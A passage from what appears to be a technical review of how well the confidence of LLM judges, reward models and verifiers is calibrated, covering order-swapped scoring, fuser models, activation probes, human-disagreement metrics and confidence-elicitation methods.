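Mistral-Nemo's accuracy of 20.3% is strange for a choice between two responses. Random guessing would get about half of the 350 pairs right, give or take three percentage points. Either Mistral-Nemo systematically picks wrong answers, or the scoring also counts something other than a wrong pick as an error.

The scoring rule that Tan and colleagues use would explain why PandaLM, a small fine-tuned judge, scored only 13.1%. Many judges favor a response because of its position, so Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, with the order swapped. A judge gets the pair right if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If it picks a different response each time, it gets the pair wrong. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first response scores zero.

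Tian and colleagues don't state how they scored the pairs, but their results fit this rule. GPT-4o got 50.9% in their token-probability test, the same figure Tan and colleagues report for it with a similarly plain prompt.

Radharapu and colleagues got very different results on JudgeBench. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was right on 64.4% of pairs, with an ECE of 0.145 for stated confidence. In Tian and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B, a model of the same size, was right on 42.0%, with an ECE of 0.474. The prompts and the sets of pairs also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. However, none of Radharapu and colleagues' eight judges fell below 50% on any of eight datasets, as one would expect if the researchers scored each pair in a single order.

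Counting a verdict as wrong when it changes with the order of the responses inflates measured overconfidence, because the judge's confidence is about one choice while the score depends on two. Suppose a judge picks the correct response in both orders on 50% of pairs, in one order on 40%, and in neither on 10%. Any single choice is right 70% of the time, so a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. But if only pairs judged correctly in both orders count as right, the judge's accuracy is 50% and its ECE is 0.20.

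The published figures limit how much of the overconfidence this could explain. If a is the published accuracy and every error was an order flip, a single choice would be right with probability

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1+a}{2}$$

For GPT-4o this is 75%, still well below its average confidence of about 0.89, and for Mistral-Nemo it is 60%, against about 0.95. Both judges were therefore overconfident even under the assumption most favorable to them. For Qwen3-235B it is 89%, which equals the upper limit on its average confidence, so the scoring rule could explain all of its measured overconfidence.

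A better design separates order effects from errors. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open-weight judges assess each pair in both orders and under three sets of criteria. The study always records the probability for the same response in the pair, whichever position it is in, so any order effect appears as a change in that probability.

### A model that weighs other judges' verdicts

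To reduce overconfidence, Tian and colleagues propose a method called LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several models each judge a pair of responses, giving a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. Another model, the fuser, reads the question, both responses and these judgments, then gives a final verdict and its own confidence score. The fuser is prompted to pay more attention to the quality of the explanations than to the confidence scores.

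| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Same model judging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence and entropy | 81.7% | 0.085 | – |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 0.064 | 77.4% / 0.118 |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.9% | 0.082 | 74.3% / 0.160 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 0.102 | 55.7% / 0.327 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 0.214 | 76.9% / 0.121 |
| Fuser: Mistral-Nemo | 67.4% | 0.205 | 20.3% / 0.742 |
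| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.441 | 49.7% / 0.393 |

Only four of the 12 fusers beat a majority vote, which reaches 80%, though Tian and colleagues emphasize the gains over single judges, such as Mistral-Nemo's 47 percentage points. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o overruled it correctly on 6 and wrongly on 112, losing nearly all the benefit of the other models' work. The best result is also somewhat inflated, because it was picked from 12 fusers tested on the same 350 pairs.

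The improvement in calibration came mostly from better accuracy. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy and ECE add up to 0.93, compared with 0.89 when it judged alone, so its confidence probably rose a little. Its accuracy rose by nine percentage points, which closed much of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Linear probes on the judge's activations

Radharapu and colleagues leave the verdict as it is and use a linear probe to get the confidence. The probe takes the vector of activations h at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the network, and computes

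$$c=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ w\cdot h+b)\big)$$

The weights w and the offset b are trained to minimize the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts already marked right or wrong, half on pairs with a correct answer and half on pairs with a human preference. The judge is also prompted to express any doubts in its reasoning, so that the activations may reflect them.

The study covers eight open-weight judges. Three are ordinary models with a judging prompt (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three are J1 versions of the same models, fine-tuned to judge. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

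The first test set comes from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the collection that also supplied the training data. The others are 620 JudgeBench pairs and about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, an easier benchmark that covers chat, safety, coding and reasoning. The table lists the confidence-weighted Kuiper statistic and then ECE for four of the judges. Radharapu and colleagues counted ten votes in two ways. Self-consistency is the share of votes for a given response, and majority vote is the share for the most popular one.

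| Test and method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | J1 Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPE, correctness pairs** | | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.182 / 0.174 | 0.135 / 0.131 | 0.107 / 0.108 | 0.219 / 0.213 |
| Self-consistency | 0.159 / 0.170 | 0.211 / 0.208 | 0.132 / 0.145 | 0.278 / 0.260 |
| Majority vote | 0.159 / 0.154 | 0.215 / 0.202 | 0.125 / 0.137 | 0.279 / 0.261 |
| Probe | 0.047 / 0.075 | 0.017 / 0.025 | 0.020 / 0.028 | 0.047 / 0.069 |
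| **JudgeBench** | | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.205 / 0.188 | 0.152 / 0.145 | 0.103 / 0.107 | 0.274 / 0.263 |
| Self-consistency | 0.077 / 0.193 | 0.231 / 0.243 | 0.205 / 0.276 | 0.282 / 0.259 |
| Majority vote | 0.076 / 0.171 | 0.238 / 0.224 | 0.159 / 0.198 | 0.271 / 0.259 |
| Probe | 0.072 / 0.119 | 0.062 / 0.077 | 0.055 / 0.059 | 0.122 / 0.135 |
| **RewardBench** | | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 / 0.038 | 0.035 / 0.045 | 0.023 / 0.027 | 0.009 / 0.007 |
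| Self-consistency | 0.039 / 0.071 | 0.039 / 0.052 | 0.033 / 0.035 | 0.078 / 0.078 |
| Majority vote | 0.035 / 0.059 | 0.040 / 0.041 | 0.034 / 0.035 | 0.076 / 0.075 |
| Probe | 0.120 / 0.145 | 0.065 / 0.067 | 0.092 / 0.106 | 0.166 / 0.190 |

The probe had the lowest ECE on the PPE correctness pairs and JudgeBench for all six Llama and Qwen judges that are not mixture-of-experts models. With GPT-OSS-20B, majority vote had a slightly lower ECE than the probe on JudgeBench (0.100 against 0.126). On RewardBench, stated confidence beat the probe for all eight judges.

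### Why the easier benchmark reverses the ranking

The judges' stated confidence is better calibrated on RewardBench than on JudgeBench because they are right more often on RewardBench, while their confidence is nearly the same on both. J1 Llama 8B was right on 84.4% of the RewardBench pairs and 54.9% of the JudgeBench pairs, but its average confidence probably fell only from about 0.84 to about 0.81.

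The same thing happens within a single source of data. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 95% of the PPE mathematics pairs, with an ECE of 0.012 for stated confidence. On the coding pairs, its accuracy was 53% and its ECE was 0.365. Its accuracy was 42 percentage points lower on coding than on mathematics, but its average confidence was probably only about 5 points lower.

On RewardBench, by contrast, the probe's confidence is too low. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe being conservative, which they consider an advantage where false positives do serious harm. A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on harder pairs. J1 Llama 8B is right on about 60% of PPE verdicts, and when the activations give only weak evidence, a linear fit that minimizes squared error gives predictions close to the average of its training labels. The probe's average confidence for this judge on RewardBench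 was probably about 0.65, closer to the 60% in training than to the judge's 84% accuracy on RewardBench.

This explanation is supported by the probes that Radharapu and colleagues also trained on the same activations with cross-entropy (log loss). For Llama 70B, this lowered the ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.218. A probe can therefore do well on either benchmark, depending on how confident it is overall. The comparison may not be entirely fair to cross-entropy, because the paper describes using the probe's raw output as the confidence, and a probe trained with cross-entropy normally outputs log-odds, not a probability.

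The probe is less impressive at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones than at calibration. On JudgeBench, the probe and stated confidence both had an AUROC of 0.58 for Llama 70B. The probe's AUROC was higher for Qwen 32B (0.71 against 0.69) and lower for GPT-OSS-20B (0.62 against 0.64). A developer who sends the least confident verdicts to a person would therefore catch only slightly more mistakes with the probe than with stated confidence, and sometimes fewer.

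The calibration tables also compare a probe trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts with raw confidences that were not fitted to any labels. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a recalibration map fitted to stated confidence using the same labels, which would also be much simpler for a developer to set up. The probe may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

Fine-tuning a judge doesn't necessarily improve its calibration. Llama 8B and its fine-tuned version, J1, were right on the same number of JudgeBench pairs, but Llama 8B's stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

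### What a verifier's score is the probability of

Generative reward models and step-by-step verifiers output a score between 0 and 1, but the event behind that score varies. For Zhang and colleagues' generative verifiers, it is that a whole solution is correct. Ye and colleagues score each step of a solution, and their score estimates the probability that the step contains no error, given the problem and the steps so far. Multiplying the scores of K steps gives a score for the whole solution:

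$$r=\prod_{t=1}^{K} r_t$$

If each factor were the true probability that a step is sound when all earlier steps are sound, the product would be the probability that the whole solution is sound. But small errors in the factors compound. If steps are sound 95% of the time and the verifier gives each one 0.98, an eight-step solution gets 0.85, although its true probability of being sound is 0.66.

Ye and colleagues measured discrimination but not calibration error. Only 11% of the steps contained an error, so a verifier that always answered "no error" would have been right about 89% of the time. Theirs was right on 77%, though it caught some of the errors. Disagreement between sampled chains of reasoning predicted wrong verdicts better than doubt within each chain did.

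A process reward model also scores partial solutions, but many developers read its score as the probability that the model writing the solution will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this reading by having the writing model continue each partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeded. They used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family and six writing models on two mathematics tests, MATH500 and the harder AIME. The table gives ECE before and after recalibration.

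| Model writing the solution | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Before recalibration, most of the error was overestimation, partly because the score depends only on the text, while the chance of success also depends on which model continues it. A strong model may finish a promising partial solution nine times out of ten and a weak model once in ten, so no single score can be right for both. A perfect detector of faulty steps would also look overconfident in this test, because it would give a high score to any sound beginning, including one that the model writing the solution can't finish.

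To recalibrate, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as a cautious 10% quantile and the median. They fine-tuned it on partial solutions to 500 training problems. Simpler adjustments such as temperature scaling often failed on AIME because they shift all scores in the same way. The low ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B was easier to reach because that model solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems, so a score near zero is almost always right.

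The overestimates matter when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Reaching C = 0.99 takes 2 attempts when p = 0.9 and 13 when p = 0.3. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and solved 22.8%. With the recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the 64-attempt budget and solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it solved with the full budget. On AIME, every model used at least 91% of the budget with the recalibrated scores, so they saved little computation.

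In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model for autoformalization, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into formal logic that a solver can process. A translation that turns "greater than" into "less than" can run without errors and even produce the same solver result as the correct one. Their 27-billion-parameter verifier takes the problem and the translation as input, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". The score estimates whether the translation is logically equivalent to a reference translation. The solver can check this equivalence during training, but no reference is available when the verifier is in use.

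On 950 translations, the verifier's AUROC was 0.961. In a matched comparison, the "Yes" probability scored 0.98 and a version with a conventional two-class output layer scored 0.92. On other styles of logic, the AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.964. These figures measure ranking rather than calibration. Singh and colleagues warn that a large change of style can shift the scores and make a fixed threshold unreliable.

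Their study also shows that a score's performance depends on which event it is used to predict. On a set of disputed translations, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.907 for equivalence to the reference, but only 0.679 for whether a panel of language models judged that the translation captured the problem's meaning. A general-purpose judge did better on the panel's verdict (0.778) and worse on equivalence (0.654). Neither score can replace the other, and a recalibration map fitted to one event wouldn't make a score calibrated for the other event.

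### Newer models, tested on their own answers

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it measures confidence in answers rather than verdicts. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times and stated the probability that its answer was right. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

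Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person who answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. More reasoning helped up to a point, with GPT-5 scoring 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

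Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, unlike the judges in Tian and colleagues' tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how the model would perform as a judge. Tan and colleagues found that models solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs with similar accuracy overall, but with large differences by subject. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems and judged 60% of the coding pairs correctly, while in mathematics it solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. A model whose confidence matches its success at writing code could therefore be badly overconfident when it judges code.

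Accuracy on JudgeBench is also a poor guide to whether newer judges give more useful confidences. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy as a judge from 70.6% to 80.9%. That gain alone would halve the ECE of a judge that always stated a confidence of 0.9.

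## Tests against human preferences

When a judge is asked which of two cover letters people prefer, the right answer depends on how the researcher derives it from their votes, unlike on an exam, where the key gives one right answer. The method the researcher chooses changes how confident a calibrated judge should be.

### One set of votes, several right answers

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators prefer letter A, and a judge picks A. The calibrated confidence is 0.6 if a verdict counts as right when it matches an annotator drawn at random, and 1 if it counts as right when it matches the majority. On pairs like this, a judge that gives 0.6 is therefore underconfident by 0.4 when tested against the majority, and a judge that gives 1 is overconfident by 0.4 when tested against a random annotator.

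Many datasets have only three or five votes per pair, so the majority depends partly on chance. If three people vote and each has a 60% chance of preferring A, A wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With five voters, the probability is 0.683. The table gives the expected Brier score for the verdict "A" at two confidence levels.

| Truth | Chance that "A" is right | Brier score at 0.6 | Brier score at 1 |
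|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Majority of three new annotators | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Majority of the 100 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that expected calibration error (ECE), when measured against the majority label, can favour an ordinary classifier over one that predicts human votes perfectly. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators labelled each pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators. An imaginary classifier that predicts the vote shares exactly always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its ECE is 0.25, because on average only about three-quarters of the annotators chose the winning label. RoBERTa, a trained classifier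 that was right 74% of the time, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted shares f with the observed shares π on each item separately:

$$\text{DistCE}(x)=\frac12\sum_{k}\big|f_k(x)-\pi_k(x)\big|$$

With two options, DistCE is the difference between the judge's confidence in its verdict and the share of people who agree with it. It is a stricter test than ECE against random annotators. Suppose half of the pairs split 90–10 and half 60–40, and a judge always picks the popular response with a confidence of 0.75. The judge agrees with a random annotator 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its DistCE is 0.15 on every pair. Similarly, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE against the majority from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

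The shares also depend on whom researchers ask. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures judges against several annotator populations separately and finds that the populations often disagree about individual items.

### Three judges against the majority

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured confidence against the majority vote because they wanted a rule for which verdicts to accept. They tested three judges on pairs of chatbot responses from AlpacaEval and pairs of summaries from TL;DR, leaving out ties. Each table cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

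| Judge and method | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4-turbo** | | |
| Token probability | 72.4% / 0.217 / 0.642 | 76.0% / 0.196 / 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4% / 0.215 / 0.550 | 76.0% / 0.194 / 0.548 |
| Simulated Annotators | 73.4% / 0.095 / 0.723 | 78.8% / 0.039 / 0.755 |
| – with majority labels | 73.0% / 0.106 / 0.718 | 78.3% / 0.062 / 0.755 |
| – with random labels | 72.0% / 0.113 / 0.705 | 77.9% / 0.079 / 0.734 |
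| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | | |
| Token probability | 64.4% / 0.293 / 0.581 | 66.7% / 0.228 / 0.653 |
| Stated confidence | 64.4% / 0.306 / 0.505 | 66.7% / 0.211 / 0.607 |
| Simulated Annotators | 69.4% / 0.058 / 0.632 | 72.5% / 0.043 / 0.704 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | |
| Token probability | 61.8% / 0.374 / 0.457 | 66.1% / 0.306 / 0.613 |
| Stated confidence | 61.8% / 0.414 / 0.490 | 66.1% / 0.335 / 0.578 |
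| Simulated Annotators | 68.4% / 0.075 / 0.632 | 69.6% / 0.103 / 0.654 |

GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities and stated confidence had almost the same ECE on AlpacaEval, about 0.22, and both were overconfident. Disagreement among human annotators doesn't justify this overconfidence, because the judge was scored against the majority preference, which is the target that allows the most confidence. The judge would almost certainly have been even more overconfident if it had been scored against a random annotator. The two methods differed in how well they ranked right verdicts above wrong ones. Stated confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55.

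A judge's stated confidence can indicate how likely it is to agree with people. A language-model judge in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) picked which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the 69 comparisons it rated 5, and about as often as expected by chance on those it rated 2 or 3.

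### How Simulated Annotators works

Jung and colleagues designed Simulated Annotators to imitate a panel of people with different tastes. It takes four steps:

1. Collect five past comparisons from each of five human annotators, with the choices that each annotator made.
2. Put the first annotator's five comparisons into the prompt as examples, add the new pair, and read the judge's token probabilities for A and B.
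3. Repeat this with each of the other annotators' examples.
4. Average the five probabilities for each response. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

With N annotators and examples $E_j$ from annotator j, the confidence is

$$c=\max_{y}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(y\mid x,E_j)$$

If the five prompts give probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 to A, the verdict is "A" with a confidence of 0.78. The first prompt alone would have given 0.99.

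The method could help because the judge learns what different people like, or because it averages over five different prompts. To separate these explanations, Jung and colleagues kept the example comparisons but replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. GPT-4-turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, which is 85% of the full method's improvement. On TL;DR, random choices produced 75% of the full improvement. Real choices did add something on both datasets, as Jung and colleagues emphasize, but most of the gain came without any information about anyone's preferences. This helps developers, few of whom have records of individual annotators' choices.

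In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) also vary the prompt, but without human examples. They have the judge write an argument for each possible verdict, then measure how likely it is to choose each verdict after reading each argument. They label a verdict "low uncertainty" only if it is the only one that remains likely on average across the arguments. Across five datasets and three judges, verdicts with this label matched human raters more often than the judges' verdicts did overall.

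Low confidence from Simulated Annotators partly reflects disagreement among humans. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of a set of response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. When the judge was confident enough to give a verdict, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with their panel's majority, compared with 81.5% on the remaining pairs. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, so even on the remaining pairs annotators agreed more than they would by chance.

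Later tests of Simulated Annotators are less favorable. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that untrained confidence measures, including this one, don't work reliably across datasets and judges, and that human agreement sometimes falls as the confidence from Simulated Annotators rises. Papers may also use the name for different methods. *SCOPE* (2026) gives the judge five invented personas and uses the share that agree as its confidence, which with two options can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

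### What raises a judge's confidence

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, studied what raises or lowers token-probability confidence. They tested six general models and three models trained as judges on 80 questions from MT-Bench and 170 instructions from PandaLM. Each model either rated one response from 0 to 9 or compared two, with ties allowed.

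On MT-Bench, the general models' confidence averaged 0.65 for ratings and 0.80 for comparisons. Xie and colleagues suggest that seeing two responses side by side makes the decision easier. The number of options may matter as much, because a rating divides the probability among ten possible verdicts and a comparison among three.

All six general models were more confident in comparisons when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows this for MT-Bench, then lists results from a separate test, Olympic 2024, in which the judges also reasoned first.

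| Judge | MT-Bench confidence, verdict first → reasoning first | Olympic 2024 confidence | Olympic 2024 accuracy at confidence 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.94 | 0.97 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.98 | 63% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.97 | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.76 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 67% |

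Xie and colleagues describe reasoning as reducing uncertainty, but the MT-Bench experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the judges' extra confidence was justified.

The Olympic 2024 dataset suggests that language-model judges are overconfident on unfamiliar material. Xie and colleagues wrote 50 instructions about the Paris Olympics to get material unlike the judges' usual tasks, and human experts chose the better response in 220 pairs. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 or more were right only 58% to 72% of the time. The average confidence was 0.97, so at most about 15% of verdicts could have been below 0.8. Those verdicts were even less accurate, so the judges' confidence was somewhat informative. The experts agreed with one another 97% of the time, so it makes almost no difference here whether verdicts are compared with the majority's choice or a random expert's.

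They also report that judges are more confident about responses from their own model family, based on Llama-2-70B's confidence of 0.95 when it rated Llama-2-7B, far above the average for all six models. In the MT-Bench and PandaLM experiments, Llama-2-70B never rated another family's responses, so it may simply be a confident judge. On Olympic 2024, where four other families wrote the responses, its confidence was about the same as the other judges', though reasoning had raised every judge's confidence close to 1.

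### Training a judge to predict the vote share

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a judge should predict the share of a population that prefers each response. They define the target for a pair x as the probability that a random annotator h prefers B:

$$p^*(x)=\Pr_{h}\,[\,B\succ A\mid x,h\,]$$

Collecting enough votes to estimate this share for every pair is expensive. One of their two training methods needs only a single vote y per pair, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. The judge states a probability p, and reinforcement learning gives it the reward

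$$R=1-(p-y)^2$$

This reward is one minus the Brier score, so its expected value is highest when the judge states p\*, even though the judge is never given a share in training. The other method fine-tunes the judge on shares estimated from ten votes per pair. Both methods used 50,000 votes in total, so the first covered 50,000 pairs and the second covered 5,000.

Each table cell lists, in order, the mean squared error between the judge's probability and the vote share, the judge's agreement with the majority, and the expected calibration error (ECE).

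| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.126 / 77.7% / 0.118 | 0.182 / 67.2% / 0.185 |
| Ten votes by the judge | 0.125 / 78.5% / 0.140 | 0.192 / 70.9% / 0.217 |
| Token probability | 0.116 / 80.7% / 0.129 | 0.178 / 73.8% / 0.210 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.084 / 80.7% / 0.083 | 0.117 / 74.0% / 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned on shares | 0.097 / 83.1% / 0.097 | 0.114 / 82.6% / 0.134 |
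| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 / 87.1% / 0.088 | 0.089 / 85.8% / 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning came closest to the vote shares for both models. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved about four-fifths of that improvement over raw token probabilities for Gemma and two-thirds for Qwen. It also had the lowest ECE for Gemma. Training raised agreement with the majority by 6 to 12 percentage points, which temperature scaling can't do.

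Squared error is the best measure here, because the ECE and Brier scores probably treat the majority vote as the correct answer. If the Brier scores were computed against individual votes, every method's Brier score would exceed its squared error by the same amount, the average of s(1 − s) over the vote shares s. In the published results, the difference between the two varies by method, from 0.018 to 0.047.

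The larger limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, cast these votes, playing a randomly chosen persona each time. The judges therefore learned to predict a simulated population. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 PandaLM pairs with three human votes each. The Gemma judge trained on single votes matched the majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but they didn't compare the judge's probabilities with the human vote shares here.

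### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the judge

A judge may give 0.6 confidence that a random annotator will prefer one response because it predicts a 60–40 split among people, or because it is uncertain which response nearly everyone prefers. More human votes would resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) calls the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. The paper tests whether a judge's stated confidence reveals its epistemic uncertainty or its errors.

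The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, predicted how the 100 annotators had voted on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Its average error was 0.23 on the DistCE scale, about three times what chance differences between two halves of the annotators would produce. Its stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100 and was only weakly related to the size of its error. RoBERTa's error in 2022 was 0.26, or 0.22 after temperature scaling. RoBERTa was tested on only part of the dataset, but the comparison shows no sign of much progress on predicting annotator disagreement.

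Lail also had the judge predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. The judge's average stated confidence was 91 when the description contained no information about a die's bias and 15 when it contained enough for nearly perfect predictions. The experiments used one model and one prompt design, so a different wording might produce a more sensible pattern.

Language-model judges are sometimes less willing than human annotators to commit to a verdict. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was that the annotator chose a side and the model didn't.

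### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

Self-consistency is based on the assumption that a judge is more likely to be right when it repeats its verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests a related idea on 15,000 pairs of arguments. Two Gemma 4 models chose the better argument in each pair, and each model saw every pair in both orders. The smaller model, labelled 4B, has 8 billion parameters in total (4.5 billion "effective"), and the larger has about 31 billion. A pair counted as resolved if the judge picked the same argument both times. Crowdsourced quality scores determined the right answer.

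The larger judge was much more consistent, leaving 10.7% of pairs unresolved, compared with 33.5% for the smaller one. On resolved pairs, its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 80.4% compared with 78.5%.

The published figures also show the effect of assigning a confidence of 1 when the judge's verdicts agree across the two orders and 0.5 otherwise. When a judge picks a different argument each time, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so 0.5 is exactly calibrated. The table counts explicit ties the same way.

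| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved pairs | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy on resolved pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 69% | 77% |
| Average confidence | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The larger judge was right more often overall. It also resolved more pairs, probably including harder ones, so its accuracy on resolved pairs may understate its advantage. But confidence rose more than accuracy from the smaller judge to the larger one, so the larger judge was less well calibrated.

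Consistency was especially misleading where people saw little difference between the arguments. On pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.25 or less, the larger judge reversed its choice 16.6% of the time, but its resolved verdicts were right on only 57.1%. Some of those errors may come from noise in the human scores, which matters most when the scores are close.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the smaller judge after training it to write moral arguments, with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of unresolved pairs rose to 47.3%. On the 6,433 pairs it resolved both before and after training, accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. This is weak evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate, because the pairs a judge resolves both times are the ones where its verdict is least likely to change.

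Swapping the order of the two responses can reveal position bias that repeated sampling in a single order misses. A judge that always prefers the first response reverses its verdict whenever the order is swapped, but if it sees the pair ten times in the same order, it gives ten identical votes and a confidence of 1. More samples don't fix this. They also helped little in Li and colleagues' test, where going from 10 to 30 votes lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.137 for Gemma and from 0.217 to 0.208 for Qwen.

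## Experiments on how confidence is elicited

A judge that reasons before answering can appear certain in every run and still reach different verdicts across runs. Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence scores measure different parts of that uncertainty, so the choice of method matters most for judges that reason.

### What the verdict token leaves out

Let x be the judge's prompt, r the reasoning it writes and v its verdict. The probability that the judge gives the verdict v is

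$$P(v\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(v\mid x,r)$$

The sum covers every text the judge could write. The verdict token's probability in one run is only the last factor, P(v | x, r), for the text the judge happened to write. That factor is often close to 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the question by then.

Take Tim's $42 again. Suppose that in 70% of runs the judge's reasoning notes that the two services cost $10 each, after which "No" has a probability of 0.999. In the other 30%, the reasoning repeats the misreading, and "No" has a probability of 0.001. Then

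$$P(\text{No}\mid x)=0.7\times0.999+0.3\times0.001\approx0.70$$

The judge reports a confidence of 0.999 whichever verdict it gives, and in a single run that verdict is wrong three times in ten. Running the judge ten times produces about seven "No" verdicts, which is a fair estimate of the whole sum.

Averaging the token probabilities over the ten runs, as Zhang and colleagues do, estimates the same sum. It is a little more precise than counting votes because it removes the randomness of the last step, but in this example that step accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from differences in the reasoning the judge writes from run to run, which only more runs can reveal.

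Even the whole sum is only the probability that the judge *gives* a verdict, and a judge can be consistently wrong.

### Verdict probabilities above 0.999

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured the last factor directly. Its judges read the evidence for a claim and labelled the claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. They had to respond in JSON, a structured text format, with a reasoning field before the verdict field. Across 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998.

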